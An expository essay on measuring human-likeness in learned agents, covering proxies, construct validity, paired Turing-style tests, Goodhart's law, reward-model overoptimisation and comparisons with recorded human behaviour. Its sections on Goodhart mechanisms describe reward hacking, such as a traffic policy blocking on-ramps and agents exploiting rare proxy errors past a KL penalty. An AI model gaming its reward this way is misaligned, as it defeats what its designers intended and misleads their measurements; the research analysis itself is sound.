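# Measuring human-likeness in learned agents: proxy metrics, what they leave out, and what happens when they are optimised

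## What does it mean for a learned agent to behave like a human?

A learned agent is a computer program that got its behaviour from training rather than from hand-written rules. Video game characters, simulated drivers, robot hands and chatbots that play customers can all be learned agents. Researchers call such an agent human-like when it behaves as a person would. Human-likeness has several meanings and no agreed measure, so researchers use measurable stand-ins for it.

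Suppose an agent has to walk through an office building from the reception desk to a door at the far end. Several times a second, it observes where it is, which way it faces and where the door is, then steps, turns or stops. Its *policy* is the rule that determines its next action from what it observes. A *rollout* is one run of the policy, in which each action affects what the agent observes next. A *trajectory* is the record of the states and actions in a run. If a person takes the controls and walks to the door, the record of that walk is a *demonstration*.

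Reinforcement learning can produce such a policy without any demonstrations. The agent tries actions and receives a number, called the reward, and training shifts the policy towards actions that led to more reward. In *Navigation Turing Test (NTT)*, Devlin, Georgescu and colleagues (2021) trained agents this way to cross a large video-game map. The reward rose as the agent got closer to its goal, with a bonus of 1 for arriving, a penalty of 1 for dying (agents could jump off the edge of the map) and a penalty of 0.01 per step. None of these terms refers to human behaviour. In the office building, an agent with this reward would probably take every corner as tightly as the walls allow, because a wider turn takes more steps.

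Behavioural cloning splits human demonstrations into pairs, each a situation and the action a human took in it, and trains the policy to predict the action. The training objective has no term for completing the task. In *Learning Human-Like RL Agents through Trajectory Optimization with Action Quantization*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2025) had agents operate a simulated robot hand. Their cloned policy opened a door in 2% of its runs, while their most successful reinforcement learner succeeded in 96%. The reinforcement learner pressed the handle with the back of its hand and pulled without a proper grip, and one evaluator complained that it "opened the door rudely".

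### Four targets under one name

A games studio wants characters that players find believable. A company developing a self-driving car wants simulated road users that do what real ones do, because it will test the car against them. Chatbot developers want artificial customers for much the same reason: they cost less than recruiting people, but a test with them is worth little if they are more patient or more articulate than the real thing. With robots, the people nearby need to anticipate the next movement, and Guo and colleagues expect human-like motion to make working beside a robot safer and easier to trust. (They also point out that someone could use human-like agents to cheat in competitive games.)

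These customers are not all after the same thing. At least four targets share the name:

1. Passing: an observer who watches the agent takes it for a person.
2. Matching: over many runs, the agent's behaviour has the same statistics as that of a human population, or of one particular person.
3. Fitting in: people who share a space or a task with the agent can coordinate with it as they would with another person.
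4. Similar process: the agent arrives at its actions in something like the way people do, and so goes wrong where people go wrong.

Matching human behaviour also requires deciding which humans to match. If 60 visitors in 100 take the left-hand corridor and 40 take the right, an agent modelled on the population should split its runs the same way, but an agent modelled on one employee who has gone left every morning for ten years should go left.

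Researchers sometimes try to make an agent match human behaviour in the hope that it will fit in with people. Cornelisse, in *How to think about human-likeness in the age of autonomy*, grants that several readings of human-likeness are possible and settles on "blending in": a driving policy is human-like if its behaviour is statistically consistent with that of human drivers. Cornelisse chooses this reading on the explicit and reasonable assumption that policies which blend in are more likely to coordinate well with people on real roads.

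Similarity of process is the hardest of the four to establish. Devlin and colleagues describe a study by de Cothi and colleagues, who compared artificial agents with people and rats in a maze. Some agents repeated actions that had been rewarded, some planned with an internal model of the maze, and some learned which places tend to follow which. De Cothi and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the three kinds of agent apart, then ran it on the humans and the rats to see which kind each resembled most. Even this method infers process from behaviour, and different processes can produce the same path through the maze.

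An agent in the office building can easily hit one target and miss the rest. If it replays a single demonstration step for step, a judge who watches the video sees a human walk, because the agent is copying one. But over a hundred runs it takes the same route at the same pace and pauses at the noticeboard for the same time, which no population of visitors does. If somebody comes down the corridor towards it, it walks into them. It also has no process for finding its way.

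A different agent might slow down early, keep to the right and stop to let people by every time. The staff would get on well with it but would know within a day that it was a machine. Kirby and colleagues, whose work Devlin and colleagues also describe, built a preference of this sort into a robot by hand, so that it moved right to let someone pass. Another agent might plan its route from a patchy memory of the building and take the wrong turnings that newcomers take, while moving at a perfectly constant speed. No judge would take that agent for a person, even though it might be a decent model of how people navigate.

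The targets conflict when the human record contains errors. Cornelisse scored recorded human drives under the rules of a widely used driving benchmark, once as exact copies and once with every collision and every departure from the road removed. The version without these errors scored lower. It is a worse copy of the record, though Cornelisse thinks almost all the recorded collisions are labelling mistakes. Anyone sharing a road with the error-free driver would still prefer it, so which version is more human-like depends on the target chosen.

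### Proxies and construct validity

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that researchers use in place of the target. For the walking agent, it could be the average distance from recorded human paths, or the share of judges who took the agent for a person. Psychologists had the same problem with personality, which they could not measure directly. They call a concept that can only be inferred from other things a *construct*, and they use *construct validity* for the degree to which a measure captures the concept it is named after. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) argue in *Measuring what Matters* that if a test of "intelligence" has high construct validity, a model that does well on it is in some sense intelligent. Otherwise, a high score may be irrelevant or misleading.

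Human-likeness, like socioeconomic status, cannot be observed directly, so researchers have to measure something else in its place. Even observable properties involve choices about measurement. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) gives the example of a person's height, where a researcher must decide whether to include shoes and hair, and where sitting height may matter more than standing height for someone who uses a wheelchair. Measuring socioeconomic status also requires assumptions about how it relates to what can be observed. A researcher who uses income in its place assumes a particular relation between the two and leaves out wealth, education and occupation.

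*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard terms for two faults a proxy can have. *Construct underrepresentation* means that the measure covers only part of the concept. Distance from recorded paths, for instance, ignores whether the walker looks where it is going. *Construct-irrelevant variance* means that something unrelated to the concept affects the score. Devlin and colleagues had to deal with this because their human players ended each recording by hand, and so stood still for a moment at the end of every video. A judge could have learned to spot the humans by that pause alone, which has nothing to do with navigation, so the researchers cut the last one to three seconds.

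In 1955, the psychologists Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl proposed an indirect way to validate a measure of an unobservable construct. Theory implies what the construct should be related to and what it should be distinct from, and the researcher checks whether the measure behaves accordingly. For example, a human-likeness score for walkers should roughly agree with other such scores, and it should not simply measure arrival time. *The Measurement Revolution?* (2026) compares these checks to a set of restrictions, each of which narrows the range of plausible measures but cannot alone prove that a measure captures the construct.

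All of that assumes we have decided which construct we mean. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, separate four levels: the broad concept, an explicit definition, the instruments, and the resulting numbers. For the walking agent, the broad concept is everything anyone might mean by walking like a human. A definition might be that the agent's routes and speeds have the same distribution as those of visitors. The instrument is the software that logs routes and speeds. Someone who doubts the logging software has an operational complaint, which more data can settle. More logged walks can't settle the conceptual complaint that the definition should be about whether people can get past the agent in a corridor, rather than about routes and speeds.

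Jacobs and Wallach argue that rival mathematical definitions of fairness express different understandings of what fairness is, though computer scientists had been comparing them as if they measured the same thing. They call such disputes debates about values. The same reasoning applies to game characters, although "values" may be too strong a word there, since the agent's purpose usually decides which understanding to use. If one team ranks two agents by judges' verdicts, another ranks them by route statistics, and the rankings disagree, either team may have measured badly, or both may have measured well but meant different things by "human-like". *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) notes that it is hard to tell which has happened without a precise account of the concept.

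Vague definitions are common across AI evaluation. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 language model benchmarks. Of the articles that introduced these benchmarks, 78.2% defined what they set out to measure, but 47.8% of those definitions were of contested concepts. Only 53.4% of the articles offered evidence that the benchmark had construct validity.

### The paired test

The usual test for passing as human descends from Alan Turing's imitation game of 1950. A judge sees a human and an agent do the same task, typically in two videos side by side, and must say which is the human. The judge cannot answer "don't know", so guessing gives the right answer half the time. The agent's *win rate* is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the agent. At 0%, the judges always identify the human correctly. At 50%, their choices don't distinguish the agent from the human. A win rate of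 80% would be no better than 20% by this standard, because the judges would still be seeing a difference quite reliably, but mistaking the agent for the human.

Devlin and colleagues ran the test with two groups of 30 judges, one for each of two agents. The judges picked the real human 84% of the time against one agent and 77% against the other, so the agents' win rates were 16% and 23%. Both agents had learned to reach their goals reliably. Yet when the judges compared the two agents with each other, both groups tended to find the one with the 16% win rate more human-like. Win rates from different panels and different videos are not directly comparable.

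Win rates from small panels are noisy. Guo and colleagues had 19 evaluators, who saw each agent paired with a human once in each of four tasks, so every agent's win rate rests on 76 choices. With so few choices, an agent that nobody could tell from a human could easily score anywhere between about 39% and 61%. Their best agent scored 39%, at the edge of that range. In a separate round, where the evaluators also compared agents with one another, the same agent won 71% of its comparisons and the humans won 74%. The 39% is the relevant figure for whether the agent can pass as human, because it comes only from direct comparisons with humans. The 71% and 74% come from comparisons against a mixed field that included some very unconvincing agents, so their closeness doesn't establish near-parity, and 50% has no special meaning there.

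Even a clean 50% holds only for those judges and that footage. The agent that replays a recorded walk would get it without effort.

### Goodhart's law

So far, we have used the proxy only to assess finished agents. Another problem, known as Goodhart's law, arises once researchers train agents to score well on the proxy or keep the versions that score best. The law is named after Charles Goodhart, who made the original remark about monetary policy.

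In the early 1970s central banks began to use the money supply to control inflation. Britain's authorities adopted a new approach in 1971, and the British economist Charles Goodhart describes the experience of running it as "troublesome and at times unhappy" in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1984), a reprint of a 1975 paper. In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he recalls that each country tended to choose the measure of money that had had the steadiest relation to national income. By 1975 many of these relations had broken down. The oil shock and other upheavals explained some of this, but the breakdown seemed worst for the measures that the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart therefore remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". He meant this as a humorous aside, and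 says it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

The popular wording came later, in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the audit of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." She was drawing on a similar line by Keith Hoskin from the year before. By "target" she means a number to aim at, whereas elsewhere in this subject the target is the property the number is meant to measure. Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more everyone expects them to get one.

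Goodhart's wording concerns the relation between the quantity one controls and the quantity one cares about, while Strathern's condemns measures in general. Davies, in *goodhart as epistemologist*, objects that Strathern's goes too far. A thermostat uses temperature as both measure and target, and temperature remains a good measure of what the thermostat controls. Problems arise when the measure is a proxy for something else. If people only want the walking agent to reach the door, they can count its arrivals and optimise that count as hard as they like. Human-likeness has no such direct measure. Judges' verdicts come closest, but only when the goal is to pass as human, and even then a few dozen judges stand in for everyone who will ever meet the agent. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes several mechanisms by which optimisation can break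 the relation between measure and goal.

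## Why does optimising a stand-in pull it away from its target?

In the simplest form of optimisation, a team makes many versions of an agent, scores each one on the proxy and discards those below a threshold. Manheim and Garrabrant start from this case and name four mechanisms by which optimisation can break the link between proxy and target: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Several can operate at once.

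Suppose the team behind the office walker shows each version to ten judges and keeps the one that fooled the most judges. The winner probably walks well, but it probably also had a lenient panel, so a fresh panel would rate it lower. In this regressional mechanism, selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raised the score. Manheim and Garrabrant consider it unavoidable with any inexact measure.

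The extremal mechanism appears when selection pushes the agent beyond the range in which anyone checked the proxy. Half-trained agents twitch, so the smoother ones look more human, and a team might adopt smoothness as its proxy. But an agent that takes smoothness to the limit glides down the corridor like a camera on rails, which no longer looks human. Sometimes the relation between proxy and target was always curved and looked straight only because the data covered a short stretch of it. In other cases, a different process takes over past some point, as in Manheim and Garrabrant's example of wind speed, whose relation to height changes above a certain layer of the atmosphere.

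Causal failures come from changing a proxy directly rather than selecting agents that score well on it. Visitors who don't know the building hesitate at junctions and take wrong turnings because they are uncertain of the way. The number of hesitations is therefore some evidence of whether a walker navigates as people do. If the team programs the agent to pause for half a second at every junction, the number goes up, but the agent is no less certain of its route.

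The adversarial mechanism requires a second party with its own aims. A games company might ban accounts whose movements score as non-human. Sellers of cheating software would then tune their bots to that score, and a high score would stop being good evidence of a human player. Manheim and Garrabrant also include cases where the people in charge create the problem by paying people according to the measure. In the standard example, which may not be true, the British in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras, and people started breeding cobras to collect it.

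### The best of a thousand

The regressional mechanism is simple enough to calculate. Let V be an agent's true human-likeness, e the error in measuring it, and M = V + e the proxy. Suppose V and e are independent and normally distributed, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Assume for now that a higher V is always better.

V and e contribute equally to the spread of M, so on average each accounts for half of any given score:

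E[V | M = m] = m/2

The highest of 1,000 draws from a standard normal distribution is about 3.24 on average. M has a variance of 2, so its standard deviation is about 1.41, and the top scorer of 1,000 candidates averages about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.6 on M. That candidate's expected V is half its M score, about 2.3. A team that could select on V directly would get a V of about 3.2.

| Candidates | Best score on M | Expected V of that candidate | Expected V if the team could select on V |
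|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |

The proxy overstates the winner's quality by a factor of two, and the absolute gap between M and V widens as the team searches harder, but V keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) give the general formula in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. The target's share of any gain in the proxy is the target's variance divided by the sum of the target's and the error's variances. If the error had four times the variance of the target, the best of 1,000 would score 7.2 on M and have an expected V of only 1.4. They point out that if this were the only mechanism, the target would always rise with the proxy.

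*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes the regressional kind as seemingly the easiest to beat, because one can use Bayes' rule to discount the score. In the example, this means halving it. The discount corrects the estimate of the winner's V, but it shrinks every score by the same fraction, so the same candidate wins. The ranking changes only if some candidates were measured with more noise than others, for example because fewer judges saw them. Better measurement helps more than discounting. If e comes from which judges happened to be on the panel, using four times as many would cut its variance to a quarter and raise the winner's expected V from 2.3 to 2.9.

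### What the proxy leaves out

Adding more judges doesn't help if the questions they are asked leave out something that matters. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) model this case as a person giving a robot an objective that mentions only some of the attributes of the world the person cares about. They assume that the person always prefers more of each attribute, that the attributes compete for limited resources, and that each attribute has a minimum value.

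The first proof establishes that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its floor. If an omitted attribute were still above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the objective includes, and score higher, so it would not have finished optimising.

Their illustration is a system that recommends content. Its designers value the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Users have limited attention, so in the model the squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. The designers put only revenue and engagement in the objective, because the other two are hard to measure. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each, for a total of 16. As the system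 shifts resources towards revenue and engagement, the total climbs to 20, when all four attributes equal 5. The objective keeps rising after that, until revenue and engagement are at about 7.1 each and the other two are at zero. The total has then fallen to 14.1, below where it started.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem gives two conditions under which optimisation eventually pushes the person's utility below any given level. Going too far in any direction must make the world either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall low enough. Under these conditions, the result holds whichever attributes the designer includes, as long as at least one is missing.

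Guo and colleagues' robot hand, which opened the door roughly, looks like a case of this, because its reward had no term for how it opened the door. I would be careful about applying the theorem beyond that.

Optimising some features of an agent's behaviour may leave an omitted feature unchanged if they don't compete for a shared resource. For example, an agent can turn its head more realistically without walking less realistically. Where features do compete, as speed and care do, the omitted one is likely to get worse. The assumption that more is always better also fails for most human behaviour, including how often a walker pauses.

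### Rare, very large errors

The calculation with 1,000 candidates assumed normally distributed errors, which are very rarely large. But an automatic score might be slightly off for almost every walk and far too high for one in 100,000, perhaps because the tracking software loses the agent behind a pillar. Statisticians call a distribution *heavy-tailed* if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve.

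A candidate can get an enormous score from high human-likeness (V), a large error (e), or both. If V and e are both normal, a fairly large V with a fairly large e is much more likely than one gigantic e, so selecting for high scores raises both. If e is heavy-tailed and V isn't, an enormous score most likely comes from one extreme error. If that error is independent of V, it provides no evidence about V, so the top candidates are about as human-like as the average one.

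El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked through several combinations of target and error distributions, with independent errors. When both are normal, the target keeps improving as selection gets stronger. When the target lies between 0 and 1 and the errors follow an exponential distribution, the target improves up to a plateau. When the errors follow a power law, which has a much thicker tail, the target improves at first, then falls back to the average it had without selection.

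They also derive a rough warning level for thick-tailed errors. Harm can begin once the fraction of candidates kept is as small as the ratio of the error's spread to the target's. With a correlation of 0.9 between proxy and target, the limit is roughly the top half of candidates. With 0.99 it is the top 14%, and choosing the top 1% safely takes a correlation of 0.99995. Harm may not begin at this level, and in one of their cases it began only under far stricter selection. How hard a team can safely optimise also depends on how the errors are distributed, not on the correlation alone. In the earlier example, the correlation was only 0.71 and the team kept one candidate in 1,000, but this did no harm because the errors were normally distributed.

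Errors that depend on the target can do more damage than independent errors, which at worst make selection useless. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the error averages zero and has the same variance at every level of the target, but selection still drives the target towards minus infinity because the error has the thickest tails for the worst candidates. A score for walkers would behave like this if it were reliable for competent agents but occasionally very wrong for agents that spin on the spot, which would then get the highest scores.

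Thin tails don't guarantee safety either. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives an example that can be put in terms of judges and agents. Suppose judges make no errors about very good or very bad agents but disagree about middling ones (V between −1 and 1). Their errors on middling agents are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 2. An excellent agent can score 6 only if its V is 6, which happens about once in a billion. A middling agent needs an error of between 5 and 7, which is rare but vastly more common. The top scorers are therefore nearly all middling agents that their judges overrated, however strict the selection.

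In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) study two families of distributions without assuming that the target and the error are independent. In the first, the two are jointly normal. If the target varies more than the error, it keeps rising as selection on the proxy gets stronger, whatever the correlation between target and error. The correlation between proxy and target among the top candidates still shrinks towards zero, and they call this combination "benign". In the second family, the error has a heavy tail and tends to be largest where the target is lowest. Selection then drives the target to its minimum, and does so faster when the error's tail is lighter, the opposite of what one would expect from the independent cases.

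### The overoptimisation curves

Gao and colleagues made the best-known measurements of a proxy diverging from its target, in experiments on language models. Chatbot developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which of two answers people will prefer, and then optimise the chatbot's answers against it. Collecting human ratings for every measurement would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used one large reward model in place of human raters. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on the labels. They then optimised answers against the small models while tracking the large model's score.

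The large model's score rose, peaked and then fell, while the small model's score went on climbing. When the chatbot wrote n answers and the small model picked the best, a simple curve fitted the large model's score R:

R = d(α − βd)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised answers' probabilities have moved from the original chatbot's. The constant α sets how fast the score rises at first, β sets how soon it starts to fall, and the peak comes at d = α/2β. Larger proxy models had a smaller β. The researchers chose this curve using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to 60,000. They attributed the downturn mainly to the extremal mechanism.

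These experiments used models from the GPT-3 generation, and no human rated the optimised answers, so they are mainly of historical interest. They showed that the rise and fall can be regular enough to predict, at least when one network stands in for another. They could not measure any gap between the labels and what people want, and that gap is a large part of the problem with human-likeness.

Kwa and colleagues later investigated the cause of the downturn. They examined two openly available reward models and found scores mostly consistent with light tails, but independent, light-tailed errors should not have produced a downturn. They suggest that the errors were not independent, and that the features a reward model overrates may make an answer worse. This is one of several conjectures they offer. Another is that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

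Kwa and colleagues also proved that the usual safeguard, the *KL penalty*, can fail completely when errors are heavy-tailed. The penalty lowers the agent's reward when its action probabilities depart from those of a fixed *anchor policy*. An agent can copy the anchor policy almost all the time but, once in 100,000 runs, do something that the proxy overrates by a million, which adds 10 to its average score. If the anchor policy already did the same thing very occasionally, the penalty is tiny, and the agent's behaviour is otherwise no better than before.

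### Matching is not maximising

In all of these results, more of the target is better. Human-likeness instead means matching people, so the ideal score on a proxy for it is the score people get when compared with other people. An agent can score above that ideal as well as below it.

In the two-corridor example, 60 of every 100 visitors go left and 40 go right. Suppose the proxy is how often the agent makes the same choice as a randomly chosen visitor. Two random visitors agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), and an agent that goes left in 60% of its runs agrees with visitors at the same rate. An agent that always goes left agrees with them 60% of the time. It scores higher than a real visitor would, although anyone who watched it for a day would notice that it never goes right. Maximising this proxy therefore removes the variation the agent needs to match the visitors' behaviour.

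In paired tests, too, the ideal score is the human one, 50%, and the same is true of distances. If two visitors' paths typically lie 80 centimetres apart, an agent that stays within 10 centimetres of a recorded path has memorised it. A team therefore needs to know the human score before it can tell whether a change is an improvement. Training has the same problem, since a reward taken from a trained judge can keep rising after the agent has passed the human score.

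Aiming for the human score instead of the maximum gives some protection. *Embedded Agency* observes that "typical" outputs avoid extremal failure, which comes from "optimizing too hard". A walker that must match a person's smoothness will not glide like a camera. But many agents that behave unlike humans can still match a human average. For example, a walker could match the visitors' mean speed by sprinting half the way and creeping the rest.

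The regressional mechanism still applies when the goal is to match a human score. Suppose that people have V = 2 in the example with 1,000 candidates, and that the reference score is averaged over so many people that the errors cancel. The team picks the candidate whose M is closest to 2, and among 1,000 it will find one almost exactly at 2. That candidate's expected V is 1, halfway between the average candidate and a person. To get an expected V of 2, the team would have to choose a candidate that scores 4, which looks like a large overshoot. Hitting the human score on a noisy measure is therefore weak evidence of a match, and the team can find out whether an apparent overshoot is real only by measuring more.

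One could treat matching a human value as maximisation by defining the target as closeness to that value. This target is bounded, so an agent near the maximum has little left to gain. El-Mhamdi and Hoang's cases with a bounded target are then relevant, including the one where power-law errors eventually undo all the progress.

### When a little optimisation helps

People still use proxies, despite this problem, because they work. In the first calculation, the team used a measure that was half noise and still went from an average agent to one 2.3 standard deviations better. Few teams optimise without limit, and the alternative to a flawed proxy is often no measurement at all.

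*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines *reward hacking* relative to a *base policy*, some existing way of behaving. A reward is a correlated proxy if it correlates positively with the true reward over the situations and actions that the base policy produces. Reward hacking occurs when a policy optimised for that proxy earns less true reward than the base policy did. An agent that improves on the base policy, but by less than its designers hoped, does not meet this definition.

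In one of their environments, a few autonomous cars help regulate traffic among human drivers. The true aim is to minimise total commuting time, and the proxy is average speed. The two are correlated under a base policy modelled on human driving. A policy optimised for speed alone blocks the on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flows freely but the drivers on the ramps never get to work. Human drivers hardly ever stop on a ramp indefinitely, so the correlation was based on driving that rarely included this situation.

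Laidlaw and colleagues prove a lower bound on the true gain over the base policy. With r for the correlation, and both gains in standard deviations under the base policy, it is:

true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × D))

D is the chi-squared divergence between the two policies' distributions of situations and actions. It is zero if the distributions are identical, and it grows steeply as the new policy produces more situations and actions that were rare under the base policy. If r = 0.7 and D = 1, a proxy gain of 1, the largest possible at this divergence, guarantees a true gain of at least 0.41, but a proxy gain of 0.7 does not guarantee any true gain. The bound also requires that the new policy never produce situations or actions that the base policy couldn't.

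The experiments agree with the theory. The penalty for commuting time was 2.28 under the base policy, and optimising speed without restraint raised it to 57.38. Penalising divergence from the base policy brought it down to 1.15, close to the 0.93 of a policy trained on the true aim. The type of divergence penalised also mattered. In a simulation of insulin treatment, penalising changes to each action failed to improve on the base policy, because giving slightly less insulin every time adds up to dangerous glucose levels. Penalising changes in the glucose levels and doses together did improve on it. Similarly, a walker that drifts slightly left at each step would look human at every step but end up against the wall. The experimental results use the best penalty setting for each method, as judged by the true reward, which a real designer can't see.

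For human-likeness, the natural base policy is one learned from human data. This makes the definition demanding, because a good imitation of people is already close to the target, so optimising a proxy can improve it only a little. But behavioural cloning often isn't that good. The hand that Guo and colleagues trained by cloning hardly ever opened the door, so there was plenty to gain from optimising something else as well.

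Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) argue in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed objective about outcomes will tend to cause a catastrophe, unless the objective contains an impractical amount of information about what its designer wants. They also prove what they call Goldilocks' Law, which states that however little information the designer can convey, there is some proxy and some strength of optimisation at which the agent does better than the best policy chosen in ignorance of what the designer wants. This is only partly encouraging, because the theorem establishes that such a proxy exists, not that any particular team has found it. The ignorant policy is also something like an untrained network, which is a very low bar for an office walker. Their argument does not cover training that scores actions directly, such as imitation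 of what humans did.

A nearly correct proxy can still fail badly under full optimisation. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses proxies that give a small reward for something useful only as a step towards the goal. For example, the office walker might get a large reward for going through the door and a small bonus for every moment it stands in front of it. Each time it goes through, it returns to reception for another long walk. The bonus would help a beginner, but if the walk is long enough, an agent gets the highest average reward by standing at the door forever.

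In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, gains on a suitably chosen proxy are still real gains if the robot can leave the omitted attributes exactly as they were. The person can also keep revising the objective so that it includes whatever matters most at the moment, which works as long as the robot wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with the revisions.

None of this work offers a way to know beforehand how much optimisation is right. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance, and conclude that general-purpose AI needs a principled limit on optimisation. For a game character the stakes are lower, and developers can simply pause training at intervals, show the agent to fresh judges, and keep the last version before the verdicts got worse. The judges must be new each time, because a team that consults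 the same panel about 1,000 versions is again choosing the best of 1,000 on a noisy score.

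## What do comparisons with recorded human behaviour leave out?

Hiring new judges for each evaluation costs money, so teams often compare their agents with recordings of people instead, which a computer can do as often as they like. The computer can check single decisions (would the agent have done what the person did here?), align a whole run of the agent with a whole recorded run, or compare the set of everything the agent did with the set of everything people did. Each method discards some of the information in the recordings, and an agent can do badly on the discarded part without lowering its score.

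### One decision at a time

Suppose there are N recorded situations, and in situation sᵢ the person took action aᵢ. *Accuracy* is the share of situations in which the policy's most probable action is the one the person took. A finer measure, the *negative log-likelihood* (NLL), uses the probability π(aᵢ | sᵢ) that the policy gave to the person's action:

NLL = −(1/N) × Σ log π(aᵢ | sᵢ)

Negative log-likelihood (NLL), where lower is better, penalises an agent for dropping a minority choice, which accuracy does not do. If 60 of every 100 visitors take the left-hand corridor, a policy that goes left with probability 0.6 and one that goes left with probability 0.99 both have an accuracy of 60%, because left is the most probable action under both. Their NLLs are 0.67 and 1.85. The second policy's NLL is higher because it gave a probability of only 0.01 to what 40 visitors did. The NLL is lowest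 when the policy's probabilities equal the visitors' frequencies.

Chess is convenient for measuring accuracy because websites store millions of human games. Maia (2020) is a set of nine neural networks, each trained to predict the moves of players in one skill range. *Human-aligned Chess with a Bit of Search* (Zhang, Jacob and colleagues, 2024) describes the program Allie, which was trained on 91 million fast games. Allie predicts the next move, how many seconds a person would think about it, and who will win. It treats resignation as a possible move.

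Allie's top move matched the human's in 55.7% of 884,049 test positions. The rate was 51.6% for Maia, using whichever network was closest to the players' level, and 53.7% for the older language model GPT-3.5. These figures exclude the first five moves of each game, which players often memorise, and moves made with under 30 seconds left. No program could get near 100%, because players of equal strength often choose different moves in the same position. We would need to know how often two such players agree to judge how far 55.7% is from human play.

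Matching moves also leaves out much of what an opponent notices, such as how long a player thinks and when they resign. The thinking times predicted by the chess model Allie had a correlation of 0.70 with the real ones, though they were usually too short. Allie resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human resigned, and in only 0.1% of those where the human played on.

A chess model's accuracy at predicting human moves can stay almost the same even when its playing strength changes a lot. Zhang and colleagues designed Allie to play at its opponent's level, and people played thousands of games online against several versions of it. Against opponents rated 2500 Elo, roughly grandmaster level, the basic version performed like a player rated 2136. The researchers then added a short search through possible continuations, longer in positions where a person would think for longer. Performance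 against the same class of opponents rose to 2528, and the average gap between Allie and its opponents across all levels fell from 127 points to 49, but accuracy rose only from 55.7% to 55.9%.

This is probably because accuracy counts every move equally, while a single blunder can lose a game. Replacing one blunder in 50 moves changes accuracy by at most two percentage points. (The search visibly improved accuracy for players rated 2300 and above, but this doesn't show in the overall average.) Players also complained that Allie blundered late in the game, although its accuracy is highest there. Zhang and colleagues point out that these players knew they were facing a program, which may have influenced their opinions. But the complaint and the accuracy figure could both be right, because the last moves of a game are often obvious and a mistake there loses the game.

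### From single decisions to whole runs

An accuracy test evaluates the policy in situations that a person got into, but in a rollout the agent's own actions determine which situations it faces. Suppose the office walker has a 99% chance at each step of doing something a visitor might do. Its chance of getting through 100 steps without an odd one is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. After one odd step, it may be standing at an angle to a wall, in a spot where no visitor ever stood. The recordings contain no examples from that position, so the next step is more likely to be odd too.

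A policy can also predict well because the recording supplies the decisions that the policy can't make itself. For example, the rule "repeat the last action" predicts nearly every step of a recorded walk down a long corridor and fails only at the corners. After each corner, the recording shows the person walking in the new direction, so the rule is right again. Without a recording, an agent that follows this rule walks into the first wall it meets.

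The same issue is at the centre of a dispute about Centaur, a language model trained to predict what people do in psychology experiments. Binz, Akata and colleagues (*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, 2025) made it by training Meta's Llama 3.1 on over 10 million choices by some 60,000 participants in 160 experiments. On participants who were not in its training data, Centaur's average NLL was 0.44, against 0.56 for models that psychologists had designed for the particular experiments. This means it typically gave a participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for the specialised models. It predicted choices better than they did in all but one of the experiments where the researchers made the comparison.

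Binz and colleagues tested how well Centaur predicted people's choices, and they also had it make its own choices, which they call a much stronger test. One experiment was the horizon task, in which people choose repeatedly between two slot machines. The experimenter dictates the first four choices, and the participant then has either one free choice or six. Centaur earned 54.1 points on average and people earned 52.8, a difference within the three-point margin the researchers had allowed. It also explored the less familiar machine about as much as people did.

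Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, judged Centaur less favourably on the same task. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, and as their choices run out they switch to the machine that seems better. Centaur predicted individual human choices about as well as a specialised model, but its rollouts did not properly reproduce either pattern.

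Part of this disagreement comes from the choice of statistic. Total reward adds up all the rounds, so an agent can earn what people earn without exploring early and exploring less later. The finding that Centaur explores as much as people is harder to reconcile with a missing horizon effect, and neither paper resolves the conflict.

Centaur also fell short in Namazova and colleagues' other tests. In one, a learner chooses between two slot machines, one paying out 80% of the time and the other 20%, and the odds swap after 50 rounds. Centaur predicted choices better than the original Llama, but in its rollouts it switched machines less reliably, and in some runs it never switched. Llama's rollouts looked more like those of a real learner. The choices being predicted came from a simple simulated learner, so the result shows that a model can be better at predicting behaviour but worse at generating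 it, and doesn't measure how far either model is from people. The third test used human data from an experiment that Centaur had not trained on. Participants had to sort cards by an unstated rule that changed without warning, and Centaur made far more errors than they did.

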